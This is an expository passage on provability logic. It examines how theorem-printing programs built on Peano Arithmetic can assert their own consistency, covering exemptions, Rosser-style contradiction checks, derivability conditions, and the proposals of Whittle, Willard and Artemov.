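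An exempting agent can also list the theorems of U instead of those of PA. By the same argument as before, its Con(A) is equivalent to Con(U) and therefore true. But U proves not-Con(A), so this time the agent has to skip that theorem. It still prints equivalent theorems of U, such as "not-Con(A) and 0 = 0". Its output is therefore inconsistent as a whole, even though the agent never prints both a sentence and its negation.

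Oxford University Press suggests that if we believe a theory is consistent but are unsure whether it is true, it may sometimes be safer to add the statement that it is inconsistent. We can test this on an agent. Let A print the theorems of PA and the denial not-Con(A), with no exemption. It contradicts itself exactly when PA proves Con(A), so PA proves:

> Con(A) if and only if PA does not prove Con(A).

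This makes Con(A) a Gödel sentence. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(A), so the agent never contradicts itself and the denial of Con(A) is false. Asserting the denial causes no contradiction, but the player still loses the game. Without an exemption, an agent of this kind does contradict itself if it claims to be consistent.

### The closed agent

The exempting agent prints Con(A) but derives nothing from it. The closed agent instead prints everything that follows from PA together with its own Con(A), again skipping not-Con(A). Its output is closed under deduction except perhaps for that one sentence.

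If the closed agent prints some S and not-S, both follow from PA plus Con(A), so PA plus Con(A) is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA plus Con(A) is inconsistent, every sentence follows from it, and the agent prints 0 = 0 and "not 0 = 0". So PA proves:

> Con(A) if and only if PA plus Con(A) is consistent.

Con(A) satisfies the same equivalence as the sentence C in T, so PA refutes Con(A) just as it refutes C. PA plus Con(A) is therefore inconsistent, and the closed agent prints every sentence of arithmetic except not-Con(A), which is true.

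Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, attributes this kind of axiom to Kleene. Willard calls a system self-justifying only if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. He notes that Kleene's construction always secures the first property but typically not the second, and that the same problem affects many systems much weaker than PA. If we apply both requirements to agents, with Con(A) as the consistency claim, the exempting agent meets both, while the adding agent and the closed agent meet only the first.

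Much less than full closure is enough to bring the refutation back. If the exempting agent also prints the sentence R, which is "Con(A) and 0 = 0", it still skips not-Con(A) but has no instruction to skip not-R. Con(A) now describes the modified program.

1. Suppose A contradicts itself. Con(A) cannot be part of the contradictory pair, since A never prints its negation. So either PA is inconsistent or PA proves not-R.
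2. If PA proves not-R, then A prints both R and not-R. If PA is inconsistent, PA proves not-R anyway. So not-Con(A) holds if and only if PA proves not-R.
3. PA proves that R is equivalent to Con(A), because 0 = 0 adds nothing. So PA proves not-R if and only if it proves not-Con(A).
4. Therefore not-Con(A) is equivalent to Prov(not-Con(A)), and Löb's theorem applies.

PA proves not-Con(A) and hence not-R, so the agent prints both R and not-R. If we build the agent to skip not-R as well, the only possible contradictory pairs are pairs of PA's theorems, so Con(A) is again equivalent to Con(PA).

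The same method protects any finite list of additions, provided that no sentence on the list is the negation of another. It also works for false additions: an agent can print 0 = 1 and skip "not 0 = 1", and its Con(A) will still be true if PA is consistent. So an exemption is no reason to think that an added sentence is true. The exempting agent does well in the game because what it adds is equivalent to Con(PA), which is true.

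If PA's axioms are true, the cases come out as follows:

| Agent | What it prints | What PA proves about Con(A) | Is Con(A) true? | Is the output closed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding | theorems of PA; Con(A) | not-Con(A) | no | no |
| Adding, with the denial instead | theorems of PA; not-Con(A) | equivalent to Con(PA) | yes, so the printed denial is false | no |
| Exempting | theorems of PA except not-Con(A); Con(A) | equivalent to Con(PA) | yes | no |
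| Exempting, with R unprotected | as above; also "Con(A) and 0 = 0" | not-Con(A) | no | no |
| Exempting, with R protected | as above, but skips not-R too | equivalent to Con(PA) | yes | no |
| Closed | all that follows from PA and Con(A), except not-Con(A) | not-Con(A) | no | all but one sentence |

### Which consequences of Con(A) go unprinted

The exempting agent leaves out every sentence that follows from PA plus Con(A) but not from PA alone, with the single exception of Con(A). Some of these omissions are trivial rewordings such as R. Others look odd for an agent that has just printed Con(A):

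- Con(PA), the sentence that PA proves equivalent to Con(A).
- "A never prints 0 = 1." This follows from Con(A), because an agent that printed 0 = 1 would have got it from an inconsistent PA.
- "PA does not prove Con(A)." *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) gives the formalized second theorem from which this follows: a suitable theory T proves that if T is consistent, then T does not prove that it is.
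- The sentence D from the truth-telling game, which is equivalent to "A never prints D".

We can add Con(PA) to the exempting agent without any further exemption. The new agent contradicts itself exactly when PA proves not-Con(PA), so its Con(A) is equivalent to the consistency of the theory PA + Con(PA), which holds if PA proves no false existence claims. Con(PA) avoids the trouble R caused because its meaning doesn't depend on which program prints it. R refers to whichever program prints it, so changing the program to print R also changed what R means.

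D is a harder case. To see that it follows from Con(A), suppose D is false. Then A prints D. This happens within a finite part of the run, so PA proves that it happens, and therefore proves not-D. A prints every theorem of PA, so it prints not-D as well as D, and Con(A) is false. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves Con(A) → D.

If the exempting agent prints only truths, it never prints D, because printing D would make D false. We could protect R by skipping its negation, but skipping not-D would not help with D. An agent that printed D and skipped not-D would avoid printing a contradictory pair, but it would still print a falsehood.

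This gives a precise version of Christiano's conclusion. Suppose A prints only truths, including Con(A) and all the theorems of PA. Suppose also that PA proves "if A prints D, then A prints not-D". Then D follows from PA and Con(A), but A does not print it, so A's output is not closed under deduction. The argument needs the second assumption, which can fail for an agent that checks each sentence against its earlier output before printing it.

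Con(A) is also about the weakest consistency claim an agent can make, and exemptions don't stop stronger ones from defeating themselves. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a believer whose beliefs a program can list, without assuming that the believer draws every conclusion from them. He defines a predicate true of the sentences PA can deduce from the beliefs. This predicate satisfies the three derivability conditions, because two deductions from the beliefs can always be joined into one, whether or not the believer accepts the result. Therefore, if the beliefs are consistent with PA, they cannot include the sentence stating that PA deduces no contradiction from them.

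The same reasoning applies to an agent that prints "0 = 1 does not follow from PA and the sentences that A prints". PA and the agent's output together form a theory that proves its own consistency, so the theory is inconsistent and the printed sentence is false. Skipping the negation does not change what follows from the sentence. The exempting agent's output is jointly consistent if PA proves no false existence claims, but it would not be if the agent also printed the consistency claim.

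### Should a good player print everything that follows?

Christiano's post takes the view that a good player's output is not closed under deduction. One objection from readers was that the game has no best strategy, so it is unclear what being good at it means. The sentence D supports this objection, since a program that adds D to the output of a truthful player A always ranks above A.

Automating the improvement can't complete it either. A program can compute D from the text of A, build the improved player, compute the corresponding sentence for that player, and so on, printing each sentence it finds. But the program is itself a player with its own text, so there is a sentence D for it too, which it doesn't print if it prints only truths.

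Christiano accepted that the game has no best strategy, but asked the reader to fix one program, such as an emulation of the reader's own brain, and consider what it should print. Such a program cannot print its own D without making D false. He argued that it can still do better than listing the theorems of a formal system if it adds as many consistency statements as it can think of, and then Con(A). This changes the question from which program ranks highest to what a given reasoner can truthfully add about itself.

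Another objection was that an agent with good grounds for Con(A) should move to a stronger system, B, consisting of everything that follows from A's output and Con(A). Printing Con(A) but ignoring its consequences seems a poor use of it. A related objection was that an agent's statements presumably follow from some formal system anyway, so printing everything else that follows from that system can do no harm.

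This is right as advice about scoring points whenever A prints only truths. Everything that follows from true sentences is true, so the program B, which prints everything that follows from A's output, never ranks below A. If A is the exempting agent, B prints the theorems of PA plus Con(PA). It then ranks strictly above A, because it also prints Con(PA), D and the other consequences that A omits. This counts against Christiano's conclusion if we read it as a general claim about which players score highest.

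But B is a different program. It prints Con(A), which describes the old program A, but it does not print Con(B). If we require the program that draws all the consequences to include its own consistency sentence among them, we get the closed agent, which contradicts itself. For the adding agent, even B is inconsistent, because PA already refutes Con(A), so every sentence follows from PA plus Con(A).

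If B's axioms are true, we can build an exempting agent that ranks above B. It lists the theorems of B and adds its own consistency sentence, which is equivalent to Con(B). Its output is not closed, and adding the missing consequences gives a system that ranks higher still. Players with closed output and players without it can overtake one another indefinitely. Christiano's conclusion is better understood as a claim about players that assert their own consistency, and it holds for those players under the condition on PA given above.

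*Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* calls it an illusion that we can keep adding consistency statements to any consistent theory forever. Repeating the step requires the theory to be 1-consistent, not just consistent. For example, the self-hating theory U is consistent, but adding its consistency statement even once produces a contradiction.

Readers also pointed out that a formal system can include an infinite sequence of consistency statements, and that Gödel's theorems apply to whatever a program can list, however it selects what to print. They doubted that such selection would produce anything much stronger than existing axiom systems. They were right about the exempting agent, because everything it prints follows from PA plus Con(PA), and set theory proves all of that. Anyone looking for new theorems about numbers has no reason to prefer this agent to a stronger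 list of axioms.

One participant instead asked which true statements about itself an agent can print if it controls what it withholds. The exempting agent is a partial answer. It can print its own Con(A), but its program must contain an instruction to withhold one particular sentence. If PA proves no false existence claims, that sentence never appears, so the agent never actually withholds a theorem.

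Christiano's remark that an agent can print Con(A), even though it cannot then print all the logical consequences, needs a qualification here because it suggests that omitting enough consequences makes the claim safe. The adding agent omits every other consequence of Con(A) that PA doesn't already prove, and it still contradicts itself. To avoid this, it would have to omit not-Con(A), a theorem of PA that it would print even if it had never printed Con(A).

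## Agents that check for contradiction before they print

The exempting agent avoided one particular contradiction because its program named the sentence to skip. A more general precaution is to compare every new sentence with the output so far and skip it if the two clash. The checking agent does this. It counts through the numbers n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for each n it takes these steps:

1. If n does not code a PA proof, go on to the next number.
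2. Otherwise, let S be the last line of the proof.
3. If not-S is already on the printed list, skip S.
4. If S has the form not-R and R is already on the printed list, skip S.
5. Otherwise, print S.

Both checks search a finite list, so the agent never gets stuck. The program also doesn't need the recursion theorem, because it reads only its output, not its own text.

Here is a short run. The third sentence is not a theorem of PA (if PA is consistent) and is there only to trigger the check.

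| Proposed sentence | Sentences that would block it | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 = 0 | not 0 = 0 | prints it |
| not 0 = 1 | 0 = 1; not not 0 = 1 | prints it |
| not 0 = 0 | 0 = 0; not not 0 = 0 | skips it, because 0 = 0 is on the list |
| not not 0 = 0 | not 0 = 0; not not not 0 = 0 | prints it |

The last sentence gets through because "not 0 = 0" came up but never reached the list.

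### How the agent comes to print Con(A)

Suppose the checking agent A printed both S and not-S. It prints one sentence at a time, so one of them came first. If S came first, A would have skipped not-S at step 4. If not-S came first, A would have skipped S at step 3. So A never prints both, which is what Con(A) states.

This argument uses only the printing rule and simple facts about finite lists, so PA can formalize it and therefore proves Con(A). The agent works through every PA proof, so it eventually reaches a proof of Con(A) and, if PA is consistent, prints it just as it prints 1 + 1 = 2.

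If PA is consistent, the check never blocks anything. The agent skips a theorem only when a sentence that directly contradicts it is on the list, and everything on the list is a theorem. So A prints exactly the theorems of PA, in the same order as the program without the check. But PA proves Con(A) and does not prove the corresponding sentence about the program without the check, because that sentence is equivalent to Con(PA).

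PA can't transfer the result from one program to the other because it can't prove that the two programs print the same sentences. An inconsistent PA would prove both 0 = 0 and "not 0 = 0", and A would leave one of them out. So PA proves that "A prints every theorem of PA" is equivalent to Con(PA), but it can prove neither statement.

The exempting agent's claim was also equivalent to Con(PA), so it was a truth that PA doesn't prove, whereas PA does prove the checking agent's claim. In the truth-telling game, the checking agent scores no more than the plain program, which prints the same sentence as a fact about a different program.

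If PA's axioms are true, the checking agent prints only truths, asserts its own consistency, and prints everything that follows from its output. Christiano's conclusion that a good player's output is not closed under deduction therefore fails for this agent. The precise version of that conclusion assumed that PA proves "if A prints D, then A prints not-D", where D is equivalent to "A never prints D". That assumption fails here. If PA proved this statement about the checking agent, PA could combine it with Con(A) to prove that A never prints D. This would prove D, so A would print D and make it false.

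### What happens to Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Gödel's second theorem still applies to PA, so PA cannot prove Con(PA) if it is consistent. The theorem does not extend to the predicate "A prints S", because its proof needs all three derivability conditions. PA proves that A never prints 0 = 1, which a consistent PA could not do if the predicate met all three. D1 holds, so at least one of D2 and D3 must fail.

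PA does prove this, and as a result Löb's theorem fails for the agent too. Assume that PA is consistent and take S to be 0 = 1:

1. A prints "not 0 = 1", and PA proves that it does.
2. PA also proves Con(A), so it proves that A never prints 0 = 1.
3. PA therefore proves Prints_A(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.
4. If Löb's theorem held for Prints_A, PA would prove 0 = 1, which a consistent PA does not.

The same argument works for any sentence that PA refutes. If PA proves not-S, it proves that A never prints S, and hence that S is true if A prints it. The argument does not apply to sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes.

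In the proof of Löb's theorem, the sentence K was equivalent to Prov(K) → S. With Prints_A in place of Prov and 0 = 1 as S, K is equivalent to "A never prints K", so it is the sentence D again. If A printed K, then by the reasoning in that proof it would also print Prints_A(K) → 0 = 1, then Prints_A(K), and finally 0 = 1. PA proves that A never prints 0 = 1, so at least one of these steps must fail. If A did print K, PA would be inconsistent, since it would prove both K and Prints_A(K). The check would then start blocking sentences, and the order of the proofs would determine which ones.

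The Henkin sentence also behaves differently. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability in PA, then PA proves the sentence. But *Peano's Smart Children* (Visser, 1989) points out that 0 = 0 and 0 = 1 are both Henkin sentences for a system with a check of this kind, because PA proves that 0 = 0 is true and that the system proves it, and that 0 = 1 is false and that the system does not prove it. The logician Georg Kreisel had answered Henkin's question in a similar way, by constructing versions of the provability predicate that lead to different answers, according to *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026).

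### Rosser's comparison of proofs

The idea behind the check goes back to J. Barkley Rosser, who used it in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. He counted a PA proof of S only if no proof of not-S has the same or a smaller code. Gödel had shown that PA does not prove his sentence G if PA is consistent, but he needed a stronger assumption to show that PA does not refute G either. It is enough to assume that PA proves no false existence claims.

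If PA is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the checking agent's sentence D, and no further assumption is needed. If PA proved D, then A would print D, and PA would prove Prints_A(D) and hence not-D. If PA proved not-D, then A would print not-D, and PA would prove this too. Since PA proves Con(A), PA would then prove that A never prints D, which is equivalent to D. In both cases PA would be inconsistent. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the Gödel–Rosser theorem that also uses the Gödel sentence of a modified provability predicate and also avoids the assumption about existence claims.

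Rosser's comparison checks only for the negation of the proposed sentence, which is not quite enough for Con(A). In the run above, it would have accepted "not 0 = 0" after accepting 0 = 0, because the negation it checks for, "not not 0 = 0", comes later. Step 4 of the checking agent prevents this. Arai (1990), in *Derivability Conditions on Rosser's Provability Predicates*, prevented it by writing formulas so that not-not-S is literally the same formula as S.

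The gap can affect what PA proves. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, constructed three predicates that use Rosser's one-way comparison. PA proves for all three that "not 0 = 0" is not provable in the modified sense, but it proves for only one that no sentence is provable along with its negation. For another, PA proves this for each particular sentence but cannot prove the general statement.

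### Which derivability condition fails

For a long time it was unclear whether D2, D3 or both fail for Rosser's predicates. Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti asked about D2. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay then found predicates for which both conditions fail, whereas Arai's two predicates each satisfy one of the conditions. Which conditions fail therefore depends on the order in which the proofs are listed. *Extensional Independence* (2025) notes that Guaspari and Solovay also found that whether all of a theory's Rosser sentences are provably equivalent to one another depends on how the predicate is constructed.

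Kurahashi's version of the predicate that keeps D2 shows how this is possible. It corresponds roughly to a printing program that lists theorems of PA and keeps testing whether some assignment of "true" and "false" makes all the theorems so far true. The test treats equations and sentences that begin with "for every" as units and works out the values of longer sentences from them. If the test fails, the program goes back to an assignment that made the earlier theorems true, and from then on it prints exactly the sentences that this assignment makes true.

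PA can prove that the output is closed under modus ponens by considering two cases. If the test never fails, PA is consistent and the program prints PA's theorems. If the test fails, the output consists of the sentences true under one assignment, and an assignment that makes S → T and S true also makes T true. D2 therefore holds. No assignment makes both S and not-S true, so PA also proves the program's consistency claim, and D3 must therefore fail.

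Whatever the order, PA can't prove that if Jeroslow's sentence J is true, then the checking agent prints it. If PA could prove this, the agent would contradict itself, by Jeroslow's argument.

Recent work has narrowed which combinations are possible. Kogure and Kurahashi (2026), in *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates*, consider predicates for which PA proves that "S and T" is provable whenever S and T both are. This condition is weaker than D2, but it still conflicts with D3 if PA proves the consistency claim. The argument, which Kurahashi gave in a more general form in 2025, applies directly to an agent. Let J be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to Prints_A(not-X), where X is the sentence "J and Prints_A(J)".

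1. Suppose X is true. Then J is true, so A prints not-X.
2. A also prints J. By D3 it prints Prints_A(J), and by closure under "and" it prints X.
3. Con(A) rules out printing both X and not-X. So PA proves not-X.
4. Then A prints not-X, so PA proves J. But then A prints J, so PA proves Prints_A(J) and therefore X, which contradicts step 3.

So if PA proves that a checking agent's output is closed under "and", D3 must fail for that agent. Mostowski's predicate can satisfy both closure and D3 because PA does not prove that the predicate never admits a contradictory pair.

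According to *Visibility Theory* (2026), D2 and the claim that a sentence and its negation are never both provable form an adequate logic for a Rosser-style predicate. An agent that satisfies these two conditions cannot also satisfy D3, so for some sentence S, PA cannot prove that if the agent prints S, it also prints the claim that it prints S.

### Stronger checks

Visser studied a family of systems that prove the same theorems as PA but include what he calls a "self-correction procedure". One of them is almost the checking agent. It accepts a theorem S if not-S is not already on its list, and it becomes the checking agent once we add step 4. The others differ in what they check:

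| System | When it accepts a theorem S | If PA is inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rosser | no proof of not-S comes first | it still accepts infinitely many sentences |
| Kreisel | the proofs so far include no contradictory pair | it accepts only finitely many sentences |
| Bernardi–Montagna | S is consistent with the list in propositional logic | for every S, it accepts S or not-S |
| Modified Bernardi–Montagna | S and the list do not imply Con(PA) in propositional logic | for every S, it accepts S or not-S |

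Propositional logic covers inferences that depend only on words like "not", "and" and "if". A program can check propositional consistency with a truth table. The system that Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna devised checks for this kind of consistency, so it rules out more than direct contradictions. For example, it would never accept p, "if p then q" and not-q together. PA also proves that the system's output is closed under modus ponens. If the system has accepted S → T and S, then T must be consistent with the list, since otherwise the system would eventually have accepted an inconsistent set.

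Visser's modification stops the program from printing any sentence that would make its list imply Con(PA), the consistency of PA. An inconsistent list implies everything, including Con(PA), so the rule also keeps the list consistent in propositional logic. If PA is consistent, its theorems do not imply Con(PA), by Gödel's second theorem, so the rule never blocks a theorem and the program prints them all. PA proves that this program never contradicts itself and never prints Con(PA).

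Such improvements have a limit. Visser cites a result by Solomon Feferman implying that PA cannot prove that any of these systems is closed under full predicate logic, which also covers "for every" and "there is".

Feferman's own construction, from 1960, gets around this limit by giving up computability. It checks the axioms instead of the conclusions. The axioms of PA are ordered by their codes, and a proof counts only if the axioms up to the largest one it uses are jointly consistent. The survey *Second incompleteness theorem* proves in two cases that this system is consistent. If PA is consistent, so is any part of it. If PA is inconsistent, its axioms first become inconsistent at some point in the ordering, and the system uses only axioms from before that point. PA can carry out this proof. It also proves that each finite set of its own axioms is consistent, so for each of its theorems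 it can prove that the theorem's proof counts.

Feferman's system satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. To accept a proof, one has to know that certain axioms are consistent, and no finite calculation shows this in general. *A smart child of Peano's* (1995) studies a closely related notion, "provable in some consistent fragment of PA", where the fragments limit the complexity of the formulas in the induction axioms.

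A program can't wait for Feferman's test to finish before it prints a sentence, but it can print the sentence provisionally. If it later finds a contradiction among the axioms that the sentence depends on, it withdraws every sentence that depends on them. Jeroslow's experimental logics, from 1975, are trial-and-error systems of this kind, judged by the sentences they eventually keep for good. They don't fit the definition of an agent used so far, because an agent never withdraws a sentence. Their consistency claim must also change to "the program never keeps both S and not-S for good", since both may be on the list for a while before one is withdrawn.

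### Is the claim trivial?

The checking agent's proof of Con(A) does not depend on the agent's axioms being those of PA, so the claim would be true whatever axioms the agent used. Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, objects that systems with built-in consistency settle the question only by apparently trivializing it. His example is the system of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze*, an attempt to derive arithmetic from logic. The system is inconsistent because it allows a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves, and R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. If we add a check like the agent's, the system never proves both a sentence and its negation, but it is still clearly inadequate.

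A checking agent for arithmetic can show the same thing. Suppose its axioms are those of PA plus 0 = 1, and its theorems come up in this order:

| Proposed theorem | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 = 1 | prints it |
| if 0 = 1 then 1 = 2 | prints it |
| not 0 = 1 | skips it, because 0 = 1 is on the list |
| not 1 = 2 | prints it |
| 1 = 2 | skips it, because "not 1 = 2" is on the list |

The agent has printed 0 = 1, "if 0 = 1 then 1 = 2" and "not 1 = 2". These three sentences are jointly inconsistent, although none is the negation of another. The run also shows how modus ponens can fail for a checking agent. PA cannot prove that its own axioms don't lead to a run like this.

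Since these axioms are inconsistent, Con(A) and not-Con(A) are both theorems. The agent prints whichever comes up first and skips the other. Con(A) is true in either case, so if not-Con(A) comes up first, the agent wrongly denies its own consistency.

A stronger check would not answer Whittle's objection. The Bernardi–Montagna system would avoid the inconsistent triple in the table, but it would still accept many falsehoods if we ran it on these axioms. Whittle argues that what matters for a system with built-in consistency is whether it would be consistent without the check. For the checking agent, that means asking whether the check ever blocks a theorem. PA can't settle this, because it proves that "the check never blocks a theorem" is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

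Con(A) is a true description of what the agent does, and it can be useful. Suppose someone uses the printed list to answer yes-or-no questions, with "yes" if S is on the list and "no" if not-S is. The check guarantees that nobody will ever get both answers to the same question, whatever the axioms are, though this is no reason to believe the answers. The plain program has the same guarantee only if PA is consistent.

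The self-hating theory U is PA plus not-Con(PA). If PA is consistent, a checking agent that runs on U skips nothing, and it prints both the true sentence Con(A) and the false sentence not-Con(PA). The two sentences do not conflict, because Con(A) is about the agent's output and not-Con(PA) is about the axioms of PA.

Whittle also objects to keeping an ordinary theory and merely describing it with a non-standard provability predicate. He thinks this changes the subject, because the predicate expresses a different property that happens to apply to the same sentences. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* supports this objection with a view it attributes to Kreisel, that a provability predicate is sensible only if the theory can verify conditions like Löb's for it.

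This second objection applies to the plain program if we read Con(A) as a claim about that program's consistency, but not to the checking agent, which carries out the check that Prints_A describes. Visser remarks that, philosophically, it is best to treat the whole apparatus that generates the theorems as part of a system's identity. On that view, the checking agent and the plain program are different systems even if they print the same list, and Con(A) is about the checking agent. Whittle's own proposal is to add a new provability predicate to the language, so that a theory can prove its consistency without a built-in check.

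## Other ways to prove consistency from the inside

Whittle, Willard and the logician Sergei Artemov have each looked for a way to prove consistency without such a check. Whittle introduces a new predicate for provability, Willard weakens the arithmetic, and Artemov changes what counts as proving consistency.

### A new predicate for provability

Whittle starts with a theory that we already accept, such as PA, and adds a predicate Pr that has no definition in arithmetic. Pr(S) is intended to mean that the extended theory, the one containing Pr, proves S. His model is Saul Kripke's account of how a language can contain its own word "true", on which we may call a sentence true exactly when we may assert the sentence itself. Whittle gives Pr two similar rules:

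- From a proof of S, infer Pr(S).
- From a proof of not-S, infer not-Pr(S).

With only these rules, the theory proves that each sentence it refutes is unprovable, but it can't prove the general claim that it is consistent. Whittle therefore adds an axiom stating that whatever follows logically from finitely many provable sentences is also provable. The consistency proof is then short:

1. Logic refutes "not 0 = 0", so by the second rule this sentence is not provable.
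2. "not 0 = 0" follows from any sentence S together with not-S.
3. By the axiom, if S and not-S were both provable, "not 0 = 0" would be too.
4. So no sentence is provable along with its negation.

D1 holds because of the first rule and D2 because of the axiom, so by Gödel's argument D3 must fail. The theory can go from a proof of S to Pr(S), but it does not prove Pr(S) → Pr(Pr(S)) for every S. The argument for D3 in PA relied on Prov(S) being a Σ1 sentence. Pr has no definition in arithmetic, so that argument does not apply to it.

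Whittle proves that if the original axioms are true, every theorem of the extended theory is true when we read Pr as provability in that theory. He sorts the theorems by how often their proofs use the two rules. A theorem that needs n uses is true whenever the sentences Pr applies to form a consistent, logically closed set that includes all theorems needing fewer uses. Such a set can contain S without containing Pr(S), so this argument does not support D3.

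The theory also can't prove or disprove a sentence L that is equivalent to not-Pr(L). L is therefore unprovable, but the theory can't show this, because it proves neither Pr(L) nor not-Pr(L).

The rules also hold if we read Pr as a kind of truth, so one might object that nothing makes it a provability predicate. Whittle replies that no theory rules out every unintended interpretation. He adds that we can include an axiom stating that some sentence is neither provable nor refutable, which holds for provability but not for truth.

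An agent that lists the theorems of this theory prints "for no S do Pr(S) and Pr(not-S) both hold". If Pr means "this agent prints", this means the same as Con(A). But the agent does not print Con(A) itself, the arithmetical sentence about its program. Its output includes PA's theorems and is provably closed under deduction, so Gödel's theorem still applies to Con(A). Con(A) would follow if the theory also proved that Pr applies to everything the program prints, so the theory cannot prove this.

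The claim about Pr can still have arithmetical consequences. If the original theory has finitely many axioms, we can join them into one sentence. That sentence is provable by the first rule, so the reasoning above shows that no contradiction follows from it. The extended theory then proves the original theory's arithmetical consistency sentence, though not its own. PA has infinitely many axioms, so this method covers only finitely many of them at a time.

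### Giving up self-reference or classical logic

Whittle also adapts a result of Anil Gupta's about truth to get a theory that satisfies all three derivability conditions and proves its own consistency, but lacks the diagonal lemma for Pr. The theory can contain any amount of arithmetic, but Pr applies to sentences, not their codes, and the language can express very little about how sentences are built. It therefore has no sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is unprovable. An agent based on this theory could assert its own consistency in terms of Pr, but it could not apply Pr to the codes that a description of its program would use.

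A third construction keeps self-reference and gives up closure under classical logic. It follows Haim Gaifman's treatment of the liar paradox. Suppose Gottlob says "what Gottlob is now saying is not true", and Bertrand then says that what Gottlob said is not true. Gaifman treats Gottlob's remark as neither true nor false, because checking it leads back to the same remark, but he treats Bertrand's as true.

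For provability, let c be a name for the sentence "not-Pr(c)", and call this sentence L. Whittle allows a proof to contain a line that marks L as an exception. From that line we may infer that L is unprovable, using a quotation of L as its name, but the proof may not go on to conclude L itself. The theory then proves all of the following:

- not-Pr("L"), where "L" stands for the quotation of L
- c = "L"
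- L and 0 = 0
- not not L

The theory does not prove L, although L follows from the first two sentences by substitution and from each of the others by an elementary rule. Modus ponens fails too, because the theory proves some S and S → L but not L. Whittle does not claim that these inferences can lead from truth to falsehood. L is true on the intended reading, but it would be false if the theory proved it.

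This theory proves more about itself than the classical one, since it proves that L is unprovable. Its consistency proof is less informative, because the theory has an axiom stating that if everything follows from a finite set of sentences, at least one sentence in the set is unprovable. Applied to S and not-S, this axiom is the consistency claim. The theory also doesn't help an agent print the arithmetical Con(A), because the exceptions all contain Pr and the agent's purely arithmetical output is therefore still closed under deduction.

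### Arithmetic in which products may not exist

*On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems from the Perspective of Analytic Tableaux* (Willard, 2013) uses an arithmetical axiom that states the consistency of the system it belongs to. Adding such an axiom to PA produced the inconsistent theory T. Willard avoids this inconsistency by using systems that do not prove that every two numbers have a product.

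These systems can still express statements about multiplication. They have symbols for addition, subtraction and division (rounded down), among other operations. For positive x and y, x × y = z is written as "z ÷ x = y, and (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y". For example, 91 ÷ 7 is 13 and 90 ÷ 7 rounds down to 12, so 7 × 13 = 91.

A system of this kind can state that if x × y = z, then y × x = z. Willard gives it an axiom for every theorem of PA of the form "for every number ...", where a program can test each case. The system therefore keeps much of number theory, including the fact that no fraction squared equals 2. The missing theorems have the form "for every x there is a y", where y may be much larger than x.

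Willard traces the second incompleteness theorem to how fast numbers grow. Starting from 2, doubling n times gives a number with n + 2 binary digits, while squaring n times gives one with 2ⁿ + 1. A theory in which products always exist can therefore give a short proof that a number with enormously many digits exists.

This matters because of how proofs are coded. If codes are strings of digits, we can join two proofs by writing one code after the other, which gives a number about as large as the product of the two codes. The argument for D2 joined proofs in this way. D3 requires a proof about a given proof, which is larger still. A theory that can't prove that numbers this large exist can't carry out these arguments for every proof. It can still form sentences that refer to themselves, and Willard's consistency axiom is one.

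### Which proofs Willard's axiom covers

Even without products, the axiom is safe only for some methods of proof. An ordinary proof can use any earlier theorem as a lemma. A semantic tableau instead starts from the negation of the sentence to be proved, breaks it into simpler parts, and shows that every resulting case contains a contradiction. The strongest version for which Willard's axiom is safe also allows lemmas, but only "for every" sentences whose cases a program can test, and negations of such sentences. The axiom states that this method never proves both a sentence of this kind and its negation.

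Slightly more complex lemmas would bring the fast growth back. For example, applying the lemma "for every v there is a number equal to v · 2^(2ⁱ)" twice gives the same statement with i + 1 in place of i. A chain of n such lemmas therefore proves, in a number of steps proportional to n, that a number with more than 2ⁿ binary digits exists. Willard's restriction excludes these lemmas because they have the form "for every v there is a w". A system that allowed them would become inconsistent if it asserted its own consistency.

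Willard and others have found where the limits lie:

| What the theory proves always exists | Proofs that the consistency claim covers | Can a consistent theory make the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| successors, sums and products | tableaux without lemmas | not in most cases |
| successors and sums | tableaux with the simple lemmas | yes |
| successors and sums | tableaux with "for every ... there is ..." lemmas | no |
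| successors only | ordinary proofs | no, for natural theories |
| none of these | ordinary proofs | yes, for a large class |

The last row shows that a theory can assert its consistency under ordinary deduction, but such a theory does not even prove that every number has a successor.

The tableau results also depend on how the logic is set up. Willard's *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) shows that they fail if every sentence of the form "S or not-S" is an axiom. Tableaux can already prove all such sentences, but having "S or not-S" as an axiom lets a proof consider the two cases separately, which has the same effect as using S as a lemma.

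Willard suggests that the restrictions may matter little in engineering, where nobody handles numbers with 2¹⁰⁰ digits. His *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results About Self-Justifying Logics* (2011) notes that a self-justifying system can prove that a version of a computer's floating-point multiplication always gives a result. Floating-point multiplication rounds, so its results don't keep doubling in length. Still, these systems take their own consistency as an axiom, and the reason to believe the axiom is Willard's proof, which is carried out outside the system.

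Suppose an agent printed only the simple "for every" sentences, and their negations, that a Willard system proves by the permitted method. Willard's axiom would then amount to Con(A), stated in terms of proofs instead of steps of a run, and the agent could print it truthfully if the underlying axioms are true. But the agent would not print all theorems of PA, and it could not reason freely from complex lemmas or assume that any two numbers can be multiplied.

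### Consistency as a list of sentences

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, keeps PA and its ordinary proofs but questions whether the sentence Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. He treats consistency as an infinite list of sentences C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., where C(n) is "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". He connects this with Hilbert, who wanted an operation that would show that any given proof contained no contradiction, together with a demonstration that the operation always works.

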